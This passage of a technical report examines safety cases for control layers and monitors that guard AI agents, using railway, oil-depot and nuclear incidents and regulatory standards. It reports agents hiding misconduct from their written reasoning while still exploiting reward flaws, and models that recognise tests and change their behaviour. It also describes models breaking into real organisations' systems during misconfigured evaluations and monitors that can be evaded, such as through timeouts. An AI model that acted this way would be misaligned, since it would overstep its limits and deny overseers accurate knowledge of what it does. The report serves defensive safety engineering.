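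A self-test can interfere with the safety function, especially when one processor runs both. A faulty self-test could use up the gate's memory or overwrite its rules. In that arrangement, ONR does not let the licensee assume that the benefit of self-testing outweighs the added complexity, and the safety analysis must include the self-test software.

Alarms can undermine redundancy too. If the owner installs two gates that report faults to the same messaging channel and somebody mutes it, the faults that both gates detect will go unnoticed. ONR warns that shared alarm equipment can significantly worsen the calculated failure probability of otherwise separate channels. It also wants the alarm system isolated enough from the safety system that it cannot damage it.

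With two gates, the timing of the proof tests also matters. If the owner tests both on the same day every ten weeks, a fault that disables both at once lasts five weeks on average. If the owner tests one gate five weeks after the other, there is a test every five weeks and the average falls to two and a half weeks, provided that staff check the other gate when they find a failure in one. ONR recommends staggered tests partly for this reason.

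### The Cambrian Coast line

In 2017, a silent failure on a Welsh railway defeated both an automatic protection and the human check on it, according to the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

The line has no lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits by radio, and onboard equipment displays and enforces the limits. Seven temporary speed limits were in force, all on the approaches to level crossings, to give people enough time to see a train coming and get across.

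Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the computer that sends these messages restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of track already allocated to another train. This was a fail-safe response, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year. But each restart also erased the temporary speed limits in the computer's memory, so trains could run without those limits if a second computer failed to send them again.

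The second computer did not send the limits because one part of its program had stopped working. That part also updated the signallers' screen, so the screen went on showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags to indicate that they were in force. Signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before they could resume normal service. The two matched, and the software enabled the button for resuming service when it should have blocked it.

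Three trains ran over the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, without injuring anyone. Its driver then reported a fault with the display.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had recognised that the second computer was not dependable enough alone. It had been designed to the second of four standard levels of safety integrity, and the control of train speeds had to meet the fourth. The signallers' check was supposed to make up the difference, but it could do so only if the screen got its information independently of the part that sent the limits. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements explicitly stated this. RAIB thinks the programmers probably did not know it was necessary.

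Before the new signalling went into service, a reviewer could have asked for:

- a diagram of the software that sends the limits and the software that updates the screen, with every shared part marked;
- a test in which engineers stop each of those parts during a restart and see whether the screen changes;
- proof that the screen cannot show a green flag unless the first computer has confirmed the limit since the restart;
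- a comparison of the printed list with the limits that a train actually receives.

The project's validation tests included one for the screen, but it did not cover this kind of failure. RAIB concludes that separate data paths, or a monitor on the part of the program that failed, would have prevented the loss of the limits. It is easier to think of requesting these safeguards after the incident, but the request for separate data paths follows directly from the claim that the signallers' check was independent.

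The general expectation is also well established in nuclear regulation. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) says that displays should let staff confirm that a safety system has started and has achieved its function. On the Cambrian line, staff could use the screen to confirm only what had been true before the restart.

Staff at Machynlleth now follow each automatic restart with a second, manual one, and use a separate data logger to verify that the limits have loaded. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving them. The daily check works like a proof test, but the check after each restart is more valuable here because the limits can be lost during a restart. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to check the limits after an automatic reload. The rail regulator marked that recommendation as closed in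 March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*).

### How AI layers fail without notice

Software that sends an agent's actions to an AI monitor fails open if it lets an action through when no verdict arrives in time. Designers may choose this to keep a slow monitor from holding up legitimate work, but every harmful action that times out is then a missed demand. A fail-open monitor that recognises every harmful command but times out on 1% of them has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. The figure could be higher if destructive commands tend to be long scripts that take longer to check, and an attacker could deliberately make a command slow to check.

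This failure is silent if the log records both approvals and timeouts as "allowed". The owner can make the software refuse the action instead, as OpenAI's engines do when its central stop service fails. A reviewer can test this by delaying the monitor's reply, cutting its connection and returning an empty verdict. The last test is useful because a program may treat an empty list of problems as a clean result.

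A day without log entries is similarly ambiguous, because the agent may have done nothing or the logger may have stopped. The owner can compare the number of commands the database ran with the number the gate recorded as approved, and investigate any difference. Where safety depends on information, ONR expects the licensee's arrangements to prohibit operation unless a specified minimum of that information is available. For the database agent, this could mean stopping the agent whenever the gate stops logging.

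Logs also need protection during repairs. On the Cambrian line, staff trying to restore the service deleted the database that had probably caused the failure and let other records be overwritten. RAIB could therefore never confirm the cause, and the supplier had to build a replica of the system to investigate it.

A low number of alerts is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Two alerts a month could mean that the agent attempted two harmful actions and the monitor caught both, or that the agent attempted 40 and the monitor caught 5%. There may also be no alerts because nobody switched the monitor on, as in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation.

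Training can also reduce alerts without improving behaviour. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct in its reasoning. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that OpenAI has observed agents doing this while continuing to exploit flaws in how they were rewarded. OpenAI now leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, and keeps the sample in training. This removes one incentive to hide misconduct, but a safety case that cites a falling alert rate should still show that the monitor has not become easier to deceive.

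### Known-bad inputs and heartbeats

One remedy is to send the layer inputs it should stop. For the database gate, a script could try to delete a dummy table at an unpredictable time each day. If this test found every silent failure, it would reduce their contribution to the pfd to about 0.00003. Like any proof test, it can't find failures that affect only other kinds of command, so the script should also try other commands, including an overwrite. Some tests should continue until a person responds, to check that alerts reach someone.

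Inserting a harmful action directly is a better way to test the monitor than asking the guarded model to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which could make misconduct look rarer or more common than it is in real use. In one study, OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone is assessing them) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. An inserted action avoids this uncertainty about the model, but the monitor may spot an artificial action more easily than a real one. Recordings of past incidents are more realistic, but designers may already have tuned the monitor to them.

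A heartbeat is a regular signal from the layer that shows it is running. If the signal stops, another program raises an alarm or halts the agent. Heartbeats reveal crashes within seconds, but a layer can keep sending them after it has stopped protecting anything. The pulse circuit in ONR's fourth group fails in this way, and on the Cambrian line the computer kept running after one part of its program had failed. The heartbeat should therefore depend on the safety function. For example, the gate could receive a fresh test command every minute and send its heartbeat only after refusing the command. The program that monitors the heartbeat has to run somewhere else, or one crash could stop both.

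### Reviewing what the layer let through

Known-bad inputs cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. To find others, the owner has to examine activity that the layer approved.

OpenAI checks for failures missed by the first of the four stages in its monitoring system, which uses activation probes, classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag to the AI reviewer at the next stage. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

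The 5% sample does not cover frontier reinforcement learning runs or internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. This is more thorough than a 5% sample, but the sample therefore gives no information about what the AI reviewer misses there. OpenAI separately lists audits of its current internal traffic as one way it evaluates the monitors, and a safety case reviewer should ask whether these audits include cases that the AI reviewer cleared.

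A random sample lets the owner estimate how many harmful actions the probes missed, which the owner cannot do from the alerts alone. Suppose the probes correctly flag 40 harmful actions in a month, and the 5% sample finds three more that they missed. The probes then probably missed about 60 and caught around 40% of the harmful actions. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases.

The sample is much less effective at detecting rare misses. A single missed action has a 5% chance of being sampled, so the probes would have to miss 59 harmful actions for a 95% chance that the sample contained at least one. If the next stage recognises only 70% of the harmful actions it sees, the probes would have to miss 85 for a 95% chance that it recognised at least one in the sample. The probes could therefore have missed dozens of harmful actions even if none is found in the sample.

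For the database agent, an AI monitor with a pfd of 0.3 would miss about six of the 20 destructive commands in a year. A 5% random sample would have only about a one in four chance of including any of those six. The owner would do better to review every session in which approved commands together deleted or changed more than, say, 100 records, and to sample the rest at random.

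## Keeping the layer working through maintenance and change

A safety case describes a layer, the system it guards and their surroundings as they were on the day of approval. All of these keep changing afterwards, mostly through decisions that nobody regards as decisions about safety. When the reviewer approved the database gate, the agent issued 20 destructive commands a year, engineers tested the gate every five weeks, and its pfd of 0.001 just met the owner's limit of 0.02 missed commands a year. Suppose three things then happen over the following year:

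- The engineer who runs the proof tests takes on other work, and the interval slips to ten weeks. The pfd doubles to 0.002.
- Staff put the gate in maintenance mode for two hours a month to load updates, while the agent keeps working. That is 24 hours a year, which adds 0.0027.
- The company switches to a new model because it finishes jobs faster. The new model issues 40 destructive commands a year.

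The pfd is now about 0.0047, and 0.19 destructive commands get through each year, more than nine times the owner's limit. A different person made each change, for a sensible reason, and nobody has edited the safety case.

### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a gauge meant to trigger alarms in the control room and an independent high-level switch meant to close the incoming pipeline if the petrol rose too far. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) explains why neither worked. The authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards in England.

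The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. while the tank was filling, so its alarms never sounded. By 5.37 a.m. petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and the switch had not acted. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal use. Raising it simulated a full tank, so that a technician could check the alarm circuit. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and for that use the technician tested it by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed overfill protection, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or it could fall by itself.

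TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, knew that hazardous sites used its products but did not explain what the padlock was for. Motherwell Control Systems fitted the switch in July 2004 and left the padlock off, apparently because its staff thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered either. Each periodic test could therefore leave the switch disabled.

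Even rare mistakes of this kind can add a lot to the pfd. Suppose one proof test in 100 leaves the database gate disabled, and nobody notices until the next test. The gate is disabled for one interval in every 100, which adds 0.01 to its pfd however long the interval is. Testing more often doesn't reduce this addition, because each test is another chance to make the mistake. If a second person catches nine of every ten mistakes, the addition falls to 0.001, which is still the owner's entire allowance.

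Meanwhile, the number of demands the switch might face was rising. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not enter these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. If even one in 50 of them would have caused an overflow without the switch, the switch faced about one demand a year. A safety case that assumed one demand in 50 years would have understated the risk by a factor of 50, even with a working switch.

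The depot had already operated without this protection. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months before the new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had run without a switch for at least nine months. Independent auditors had examined the site, but according to the COMAH Competent Authority, they checked that management systems existed but not that people used them. Parts of the site's own safety report described what the company hoped to do rather than what it did.

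A formal review of the new switch in 2004 could have exposed the problem by comparing its test procedure with the old one. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is a stronger remedy than a better instruction about padlocks because it works even if the technician has never read the instruction.

### Salem

At Salem, two circuit breakers supplied power to the reactor's control rods, and opening either one would drop the rods and shut down the reactor. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage attachment and a shunt trip. The automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage attachment, which turned an electrical signal into a mechanical movement. The manual switch in the control room operated both devices.

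On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20% power when an operator shut it down manually. The protection system had also sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker had opened in response. The staff didn't notice. According to the NRC, their review concentrated on the reasons for the manual shutdown. Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers again failed to open automatically, and an operator shut the reactor down after 25 seconds. The company discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when questions from an NRC team led it to re-examine a computer printout of the first event.

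*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) records that a breaker on Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982, and that another failure followed during a real shutdown in January 1983. The company blamed the second failure on dirt and corrosion, and had the attachments on all the Unit 1 breakers cleaned, lubricated and adjusted, supervised by a representative from Westinghouse, the manufacturer. The work orders described the equipment as not related to safety, so the job received no quality assurance review. It also did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations, from 1974. Salem had no written procedure for maintaining the breakers, and nobody had carried out a programme of preventive maintenance since they were installed.

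NRC staff concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dirt and more frequent operation than the designers intended probably contributed. The NRC staff could not determine the cause with more certainty because the failed attachments had been lubricated soon after the event, and nobody could then make them fail again.

Staff tested each breaker through its undervoltage attachment every two months and also regularly opened it with the shunt trip. But the shunt trip tests did not check the undervoltage attachment, which the automatic system depended on, and they added wear. The NRC judged the programme ineffective and required a new one before the reactor could restart.

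| When | Tests required at Salem |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours before each start-up | The undervoltage trip, the shunt trip and the manual switches, each tested separately |
| Every month | Both trips, with the breaker's response time |
| Every six months | Three timed trips, the force needed to open the breaker, the force the attachment delivers and the voltage at which it acts, followed by servicing and a repeat of the measurements |

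The force measurements are particularly useful because they can show a latch wearing before it fails, whereas a test that records only "opened" or "did not open" shows the wear only after failure. Salem had to declare a breaker inoperable if the attachment delivered less than twice the force that the breaker needed. The company also had to notify the NRC before making any repair, which gave investigators a chance to see the fault before lubrication removed it.

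### The diversity rule

In an event like Salem's, which engineers call an "anticipated transient without scram", the reactor's automatic shutdown, or scram, fails after a foreseeable disturbance. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) recounts the long dispute about how likely this was. Estimates of the shutdown system's pfd in the 1970s ranged from 0.000003 to 0.00011. After Salem, the baseline figure for Westinghouse reactors was 0.0002. Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, forwarded a paper recommending new design requirements. The NRC's research office had prepared the paper with help from the Salem task force. The NRC issued the rule in June 1984.

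The rule is section 50.62 of Title 10 in the US federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* gives different requirements for different reactors:

- Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that automatically starts the auxiliary or emergency feedwater, which carries heat away, and shuts down the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the reactor trip system and independent of it, from the sensor output to the final device that acts.
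- Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or by Babcock and Wilcox must also have a second, diverse system for cutting power to the control rods.
- Boiling water reactors must have a diverse way to insert the rods, a system that injects a boron solution to stop the nuclear reaction, and an automatic trip for the recirculation pumps.

Salem's reactors came from Westinghouse, so this rule required equipment there to limit the damage if the rods stayed out, but not a second shutdown system. Separate NRC orders in July 1983, listed in the NRC's *Issue 75*, dealt with the breakers. Among other changes, they required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that the automatic system would have two different mechanisms for opening each breaker.

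At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr pointed out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management, and asked how a diverse shutdown system matched that problem. His doubt was reasonable, because the same organisation would maintain both systems and could neglect both. Diversity still helps against some kinds of neglect, since a latch that sticks without lubricant does not stop a different device from working. But diversity can't replace maintenance, so the July 1983 orders also required companies to classify shutdown equipment as safety-related, keep the manufacturer's instructions up to date, test equipment after maintenance and establish the causes of an unplanned shutdown before restarting. The NRC also recommended a reliability programme for the shutdown system, but did not make it part of the rule.

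The NRC found in 2003 that the rule had reduced the risk at reasonable cost. No shutdown system had failed completely since 1984. Automatic shutdowns had also fallen, from an average of about four per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997, so the equipment was needed less often.

The same review found that changes to the fuel could reverse some of this progress. In a pressurised water reactor, hotter water normally slows the nuclear reaction, which limits the pressure if the rods fail to drop. Early in a fuel cycle this effect can be too weak, and the pressure may then rise so high that the analysis does not credit the backup equipment. Westinghouse plants generally kept this period to 1% of the time, but fuel designed for longer cycles and higher power can extend it. If it grew to 10%, the analysis would not credit the backup for ten times as much of the year, even though the equipment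 itself had not changed. Fuel that stayed in the reactor longer had also bent unexpectedly, and in some cases the rods had dropped slowly or incompletely.

### What to ask for

A reviewer who visits after approval needs records of what has happened to the layer since.

| Record | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| Test results | Whether staff recorded how the layer performed before they cleaned or adjusted it |
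| Overdue tests | How late each test was, and what the delay does to the claimed pfd |
| Time in bypass | Actual hours out of service, compared with the hours that the safety case assumed |
| Reinstatement checks | Whether a second person confirmed that the layer was back in working order, and how |
| Indication of inoperable channels | Whether people running the system can see at once that part of the layer is out of service |
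| Failure trends | Repeated faults, including those that staff cleared without a formal repair |
| Change records | Every change to the layer, the guarded system or their settings, and who assessed its effect on the safety case |

The first of these checks is easy to overlook. If technicians clean a latch before testing it, the record shows that the latch works when clean. It doesn't show whether the latch would have worked during the previous two months, when it was dirty and the plant was relying on it.

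A second signature on the reinstatement form may also provide little assurance. At Buncefield, a second person who believed the padlock was for security would have signed too. The check has to show that the layer would now act, so the second person should confirm the lever's position against a diagram or, for the database gate, try to delete a dummy table after the engineer has left maintenance mode.

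US nuclear regulation requires a visible warning when part of a safety system is out of service. The NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to the owners of the River Bend plant, traces the requirement to an IEEE standard and cites Regulatory Guide 1.47 for guidance on meeting it. The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) announced the guide's first revision, and the NRC's later *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no issues with it.

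The requirement applies to channels that somebody has bypassed or deliberately made inoperable. A warning light of this kind would not have revealed the worn latches at Salem, and it could have revealed the lever at Buncefield only if a sensor had monitored the lever's position. A reviewer should ask what switches the warning on. If it comes on only when an engineer fills in a bypass form, it will miss every bypass the engineer forgot to record. The database gate could instead send its actual operating mode to the screen that staff use to start the agent.

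### UK licence conditions

At a UK nuclear site, most of these records are a legal matter. The site licence carries standard conditions, and breaching one is a criminal offence. ONR links its guidance on safety systems to six of them:

- *Condition 27* forbids the licensee to operate a plant unless suitable and sufficient safety devices are properly connected and in good working order.
- *Condition 28* requires regular examination, maintenance and testing. Qualified people must do the work under written schemes, at the intervals set in a maintenance schedule, and report the results.
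- *Conditions 23 and 24* require operating rules, which set the limits for safe operation, and written instructions for staying within them. A rule might specify the minimum number of channels in service.
- *Conditions 14 and 15* require arrangements for producing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically.

Condition 22, which is not on that list, covers modifications to the plant.

These conditions let an inspector act before anything goes wrong. Under condition 28, an overdue test is a breach in itself unless ONR has agreed to extend the interval, so the inspector need not prove that the layer would have failed. Inspectors can enter the site, examine records and question staff. They can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for putting a breach right, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury. ONR can also direct a licensee to shut down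 an operation, and it can prosecute.

An inspector can learn a lot by tracing one safety device through the records. For Tank 912, the inspector would have gone from the purchase order to the manufacturer's instructions, the installation record, the test procedure and finally the lever. The paperwork might have looked complete, and the problem might have emerged only when the inspector asked somebody what the padlock was for.

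### When the guarded AI system changes

AI systems change often, and many changes need no physical work. A company can replace an agent's model by editing one line in a settings file. This leaves the control layer unchanged, but the evidence for it may no longer apply.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What the owner should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | How often it attempts harm, what kinds of harm it attempts, how well it finds ways round the layer, and how many of its mistakes the monitor misses | The demand estimate, the search for unguarded routes, and tests of the monitor on the new model's own actions |
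| New tool | The list of routes by which the agent can act | The route list, and a test that the layer checks the new tool |
| New prompt or standing instructions | The demand frequency and the form of the agent's commands | The demand estimate, and a sample of monitor tests |
| New model inside the monitor | Every measured miss rate and false alarm rate | The full set of monitor tests |
| New kind of data in the database | The specification's account of what counts as destructive | The search for ways to make the data unusable |

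When the agent's model changes, a simple gate keeps more of its evidence than an AI monitor does. If the gate refuses every deletion regardless of which agent sends it, its 4,600 failure-free tests still support the same probability of failure on demand for deletions. The owner only has to check how often the new model attempts deletions and by what routes. The AI monitor's miss rate was measured on a particular pair of models, so it doesn't cover the new pair.

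Changing the model can also leave a monitor with less information. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'. A monitor that depends on written reasoning may therefore miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, even if Astra misbehaves no more often than earlier models.

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of every 100 harmful sessions by an older model. It catches 30 from the agent's actions, and the other 60 only because the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. If a new model's reasoning reveals only half of those 60, the monitor catches 60 of every 100, and its pfd rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with no change to its code. The number of alerts also falls by a third, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour by the new model. The safety case should therefore record what share of detections depends on reasoning, and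 the owner should repeat the tests with the reasoning hidden. In this example, those tests would give a pfd of 0.7, the figure to plan for if future models' reasoning reveals nothing useful.

The owner can limit disruption by keeping the old model in service until the new one has passed the tests. Changing the model, tools and prompt on separate days lets staff tell which change caused a new problem. Most of the tests can run automatically, but someone has to search for routes that no existing test covers.

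### Configuration lapses

A layer can also fail because someone misconfigured it for a single run. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A safety case for such an evaluation might correctly describe a design that confines the model to a test network and cite sound tests of that design, but neither the description nor the tests would establish that staff had configured a particular run to match the design.

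The disabled lever at Buncefield was a similar lapse, since the switch could have worked if someone had left the lever in the right position. Salem's new tests are a better model for AI evaluations. Staff there had to test the trips within 24 hours of each start-up, however well the breakers had performed the month before. Before each evaluation, a script could try to reach several outside addresses from inside the test environment and block the run if any attempt succeeded. The script has to run with the agent's own permissions and in the actual environment, since checking only the template would miss any changes staff made after building the environment from it. Settings can also change during a long run, so the script should repeat the attempts at intervals.

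### Safety cases that update themselves

AI systems change faster than people can rewrite documents, so some researchers propose safety cases that software keeps up to date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) stores each piece of evidence as a machine-readable record. The record identifies the property, describes it in words, and gives the measure, the result, the supporting evidence and the test conditions. The supporting evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact component that engineers tested. If they replace the component, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the old result does not count for the new version.

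Software then combines the records into a claim about the whole system and blocks deployment if the result violates a set policy. One example policy allows deployment only if the system scores above 0.95 for jailbreak resistance and the claim that it is truthful is valid. The truthfulness claim depends on records about how accurate the system's data is and how well it finds relevant documents.

Checking a monitor's fingerprint against its test record would catch an unannounced change to the monitor, but it might not catch a change to the agent, because the fingerprint still matches after the company replaces the agent. The record's list of test conditions should therefore include the agent's version, tools and prompt, and the software should block deployment when any of them differs from the record.

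The rules for combining results also need scrutiny. Zhao suggests that when two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious rule would give the pair the lower score, 0.6. This score is too high if the system works only when both models are right, because in the worst case they fail on different inputs and the system is right only 40% of the time. Zhao demonstrated the method in one case study, using a prototype that answers questions by looking up documents. The prototype is evidence that software can enforce such a policy, but much weaker evidence that the policy would keep a complicated agent safe.

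Other proposals update the reliability figures themselves from use. CUBICS, by Herd and colleagues, keeps a separate failure estimate for each operating situation and records how uncertain each estimate is. With their usual setting for a result that is either success or failure, the uncertainty after n observations is 2 / (n + 2), so it falls to 0.1 after 18 observations and 0.01 after 198. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the observation between the possible situations. If it is 70% confident of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

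The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, so a new model can make its estimates misleading. Suppose a monitor missed 50 of 1,000 harmful sessions by the old agent, then misses 30 of the first 100 by the new one. Pooling all the results gives a miss rate of about 7%, although the rate for the new agent appears to be 30%. The owner should start a new record for each model and accept the high uncertainty that comes with it. Otherwise, if the monitor does worse on the new model, the old results will keep the estimate too low for a long time.

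### When to withdraw credit

An updated figure protects nobody unless something happens when it gets worse. The safety case should therefore state in advance which events suspend the layer's credit, because people who want to keep a system running can usually find a reason to wait. For the database gate, the triggers might be:

- *A missed command.* If the gate's pfd really were 0.001, the chance of any miss in a year with 20 demands would be only 2%, so a single miss is good reason to doubt the claim.
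- *Too many demands.* At 20 a year, the owner should expect five destructive commands in three months. The chance of 11 or more is about 1.4% if they arrive at random.
- *Too much time out of service.* Nine hours in a year would use up the whole allowance.
- *A failed or overdue proof test.*
- *An untested combination.* The agent, monitor, tools or permissions differ from those in the test records.
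- *Missing information.* The gate's logs have stopped, so nobody can tell whether any of the other triggers has occurred.

Some of these can happen without the gate becoming less reliable. If the agent now issues 40 destructive commands a year, for example, the gate may be as reliable as before, but it needs a pfd of 0.0005 to meet the same limit. The owner could either run more tests to support that figure or reduce the number of commands. After a missed command or a failed proof test, the owner should assume a pfd of 1 until engineers have found the cause, repaired the gate and repeated the tests.

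The safety case also has to say what the agent may do in the meantime. The agent could stop work, or continue with a database account that cannot change or delete anything. Software can apply this restriction automatically when a test is overdue or a version does not match. If the decision to restrict the agent needs judgement, someone who is not responsible for its deadlines should make it. At Buncefield, a rule that took a tank out of use whenever its switch was not working would have stopped deliveries into Tank 912 in April 2004. It would not have stopped them in December 2005, when the switch's lever was in the lowered position, because everyone at the depot believed the switch was working.

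## What regulators and reviewers accept when the guarded system is an AI

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will always behave well, so its owner has a reason to put a control layer around it and ask reviewers to judge the layer instead. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and machinery generally let a conventional layer reduce the evidence needed about the AI, as long as the layer itself meets the full standard for the hazard. Developers of frontier AI work under looser rules, and many of the layers they rely on are AI models too.

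### Nuclear regulators

ONR and the Environment Agency explored the question in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposal with no licence at stake. Their 2023 report covers the possible use of AI to assess the structural integrity of plant and to control robots in confined spaces. The regulators neither approved nor refused either use, so the exercise shows how they might approach an AI safety case but sets no precedent.

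In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They relate the risk from an AI system mainly to the consequences if it fails and to how much it can do without a person. Engineers cannot yet reliably estimate how likely an AI component is to fail, so the regulators want the whole system designed to keep the plant safe when the AI is wrong. Conventional protection around the AI is one way to do this.

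Such protection could greatly reduce the evidence needed. Suppose an AI program adjusts the cooling of a tank, and a hard-wired trip with a pfd of 0.001 shuts the process down if the tank gets too hot. If the owner can tolerate one overheated tank in 100 years, then with the trip in place they can tolerate up to ten dangerous settings a year from the AI. One year in shadow mode without a dangerous setting would support a rate of no more than three a year at 95% confidence, which is within that limit. Without the trip, the owner would need about 300 years of shadow mode without a dangerous setting.

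The trip therefore replaces an impossible requirement for evidence about the AI with one that is easy to meet. The owner still needs some evidence, because the AI's mistakes determine how often the trip has to act. The owner also has to show that the AI cannot interfere with the trip.

### Aviation authorities

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard revised in 2021, covers runtime assurance, which means putting a simple monitor around a complex function that nobody can verify by the usual methods. The monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed one, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a simple recovery function, such as one that makes a drone hover. The developer has to assure the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the data they use to the level that the hazard requires, but can assure the complex function to a lower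 level.

A delivery drone with a learned route planner might have to stay inside a boundary. If it flies at 15 metres a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop. It travels another 7.5 metres if the monitor and switch take half a second to act, so the monitor must intervene at least 45 metres from the boundary. The safety case needs evidence for the drone's position data, its braking in strong wind and the half-second delay, but very little evidence about how the planner chooses routes.

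The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must accept the standard as a way of meeting the rules for the aircraft in question before an applicant can rely on it. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA says it intends to start with lower-risk uses, and it distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A runtime layer is easier to justify around learned AI, because a demand frequency measured before service is more likely to stay accurate.

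The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the layer a smaller role. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning expects an applicant to provide evidence about the data, the training process and how well people can understand the model's output. EASA accepts that this evidence may leave a residual risk, because nobody can fully explain how the model works. The applicant can reduce that risk by monitoring the output and switching to a traditional backup. The layer therefore compensates for gaps in the evidence about the AI but does not replace that evidence. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on the guidance.

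### Machinery and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its role. Some AI performs part of the safety function. Some lies outside that function but can affect it indirectly, for example by increasing the number of demands on it. Other AI has no effect on the function because designers have separated the two and limited what the AI can do.

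The database agent belongs in this middle group if its gate uses fixed rules, so the owner has to estimate its demand frequency but need not treat it as safety equipment. An AI monitor that blocks commands performs part of the safety function and needs much more evidence. The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient, technology for which engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, and technology for which they cannot. Few reviewers would put a large language model in the first class. ISO and IEC have been preparing a fuller successor to the report, TS 22440.

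The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes a similar distinction. If a safety component relies on machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it. Suppose an AI program plans a factory robot's movements and an ordinary light curtain stops the robot when somebody comes near. The planner does not trigger this requirement, because the light curtain performs the safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the curtain with a camera that has learned to recognise people, the camera may need independent assessment. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before sale.

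In each of these sectors, the layer gets credit for checking something engineers can measure and moving the system to a known safe state. Engineers have far fewer such measurements for a frontier AI agent that writes software for a whole day.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its September 2026 guidelines are a first attempt to specify what a safety case should contain. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. A rule limited to training runs would not have required a safety case for OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, which was neither a training run nor a deployment.

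The guidelines have three technical parts, and each leaves a reviewer with something to establish.

| Part | What OpenAI recommends | What a reviewer still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested | Whether good behaviour in training continues in real work |
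| Containment | Strengthen the sandboxes and the infrastructure behind them, and use versions of the model from the training run to attack both | Whether a later, more capable version could still escape |
| Monitoring | Use a monitor that misses very little, with urgent alerts that can pause the run | How often the monitor misses kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before |

OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This would preserve the kind of evidence that staff on the Cambrian line accidentally destroyed.

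The review process is closer to established safety practice than the technical list is. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article, describes it as follows:

1. The team responsible for the training run completes the safety case.
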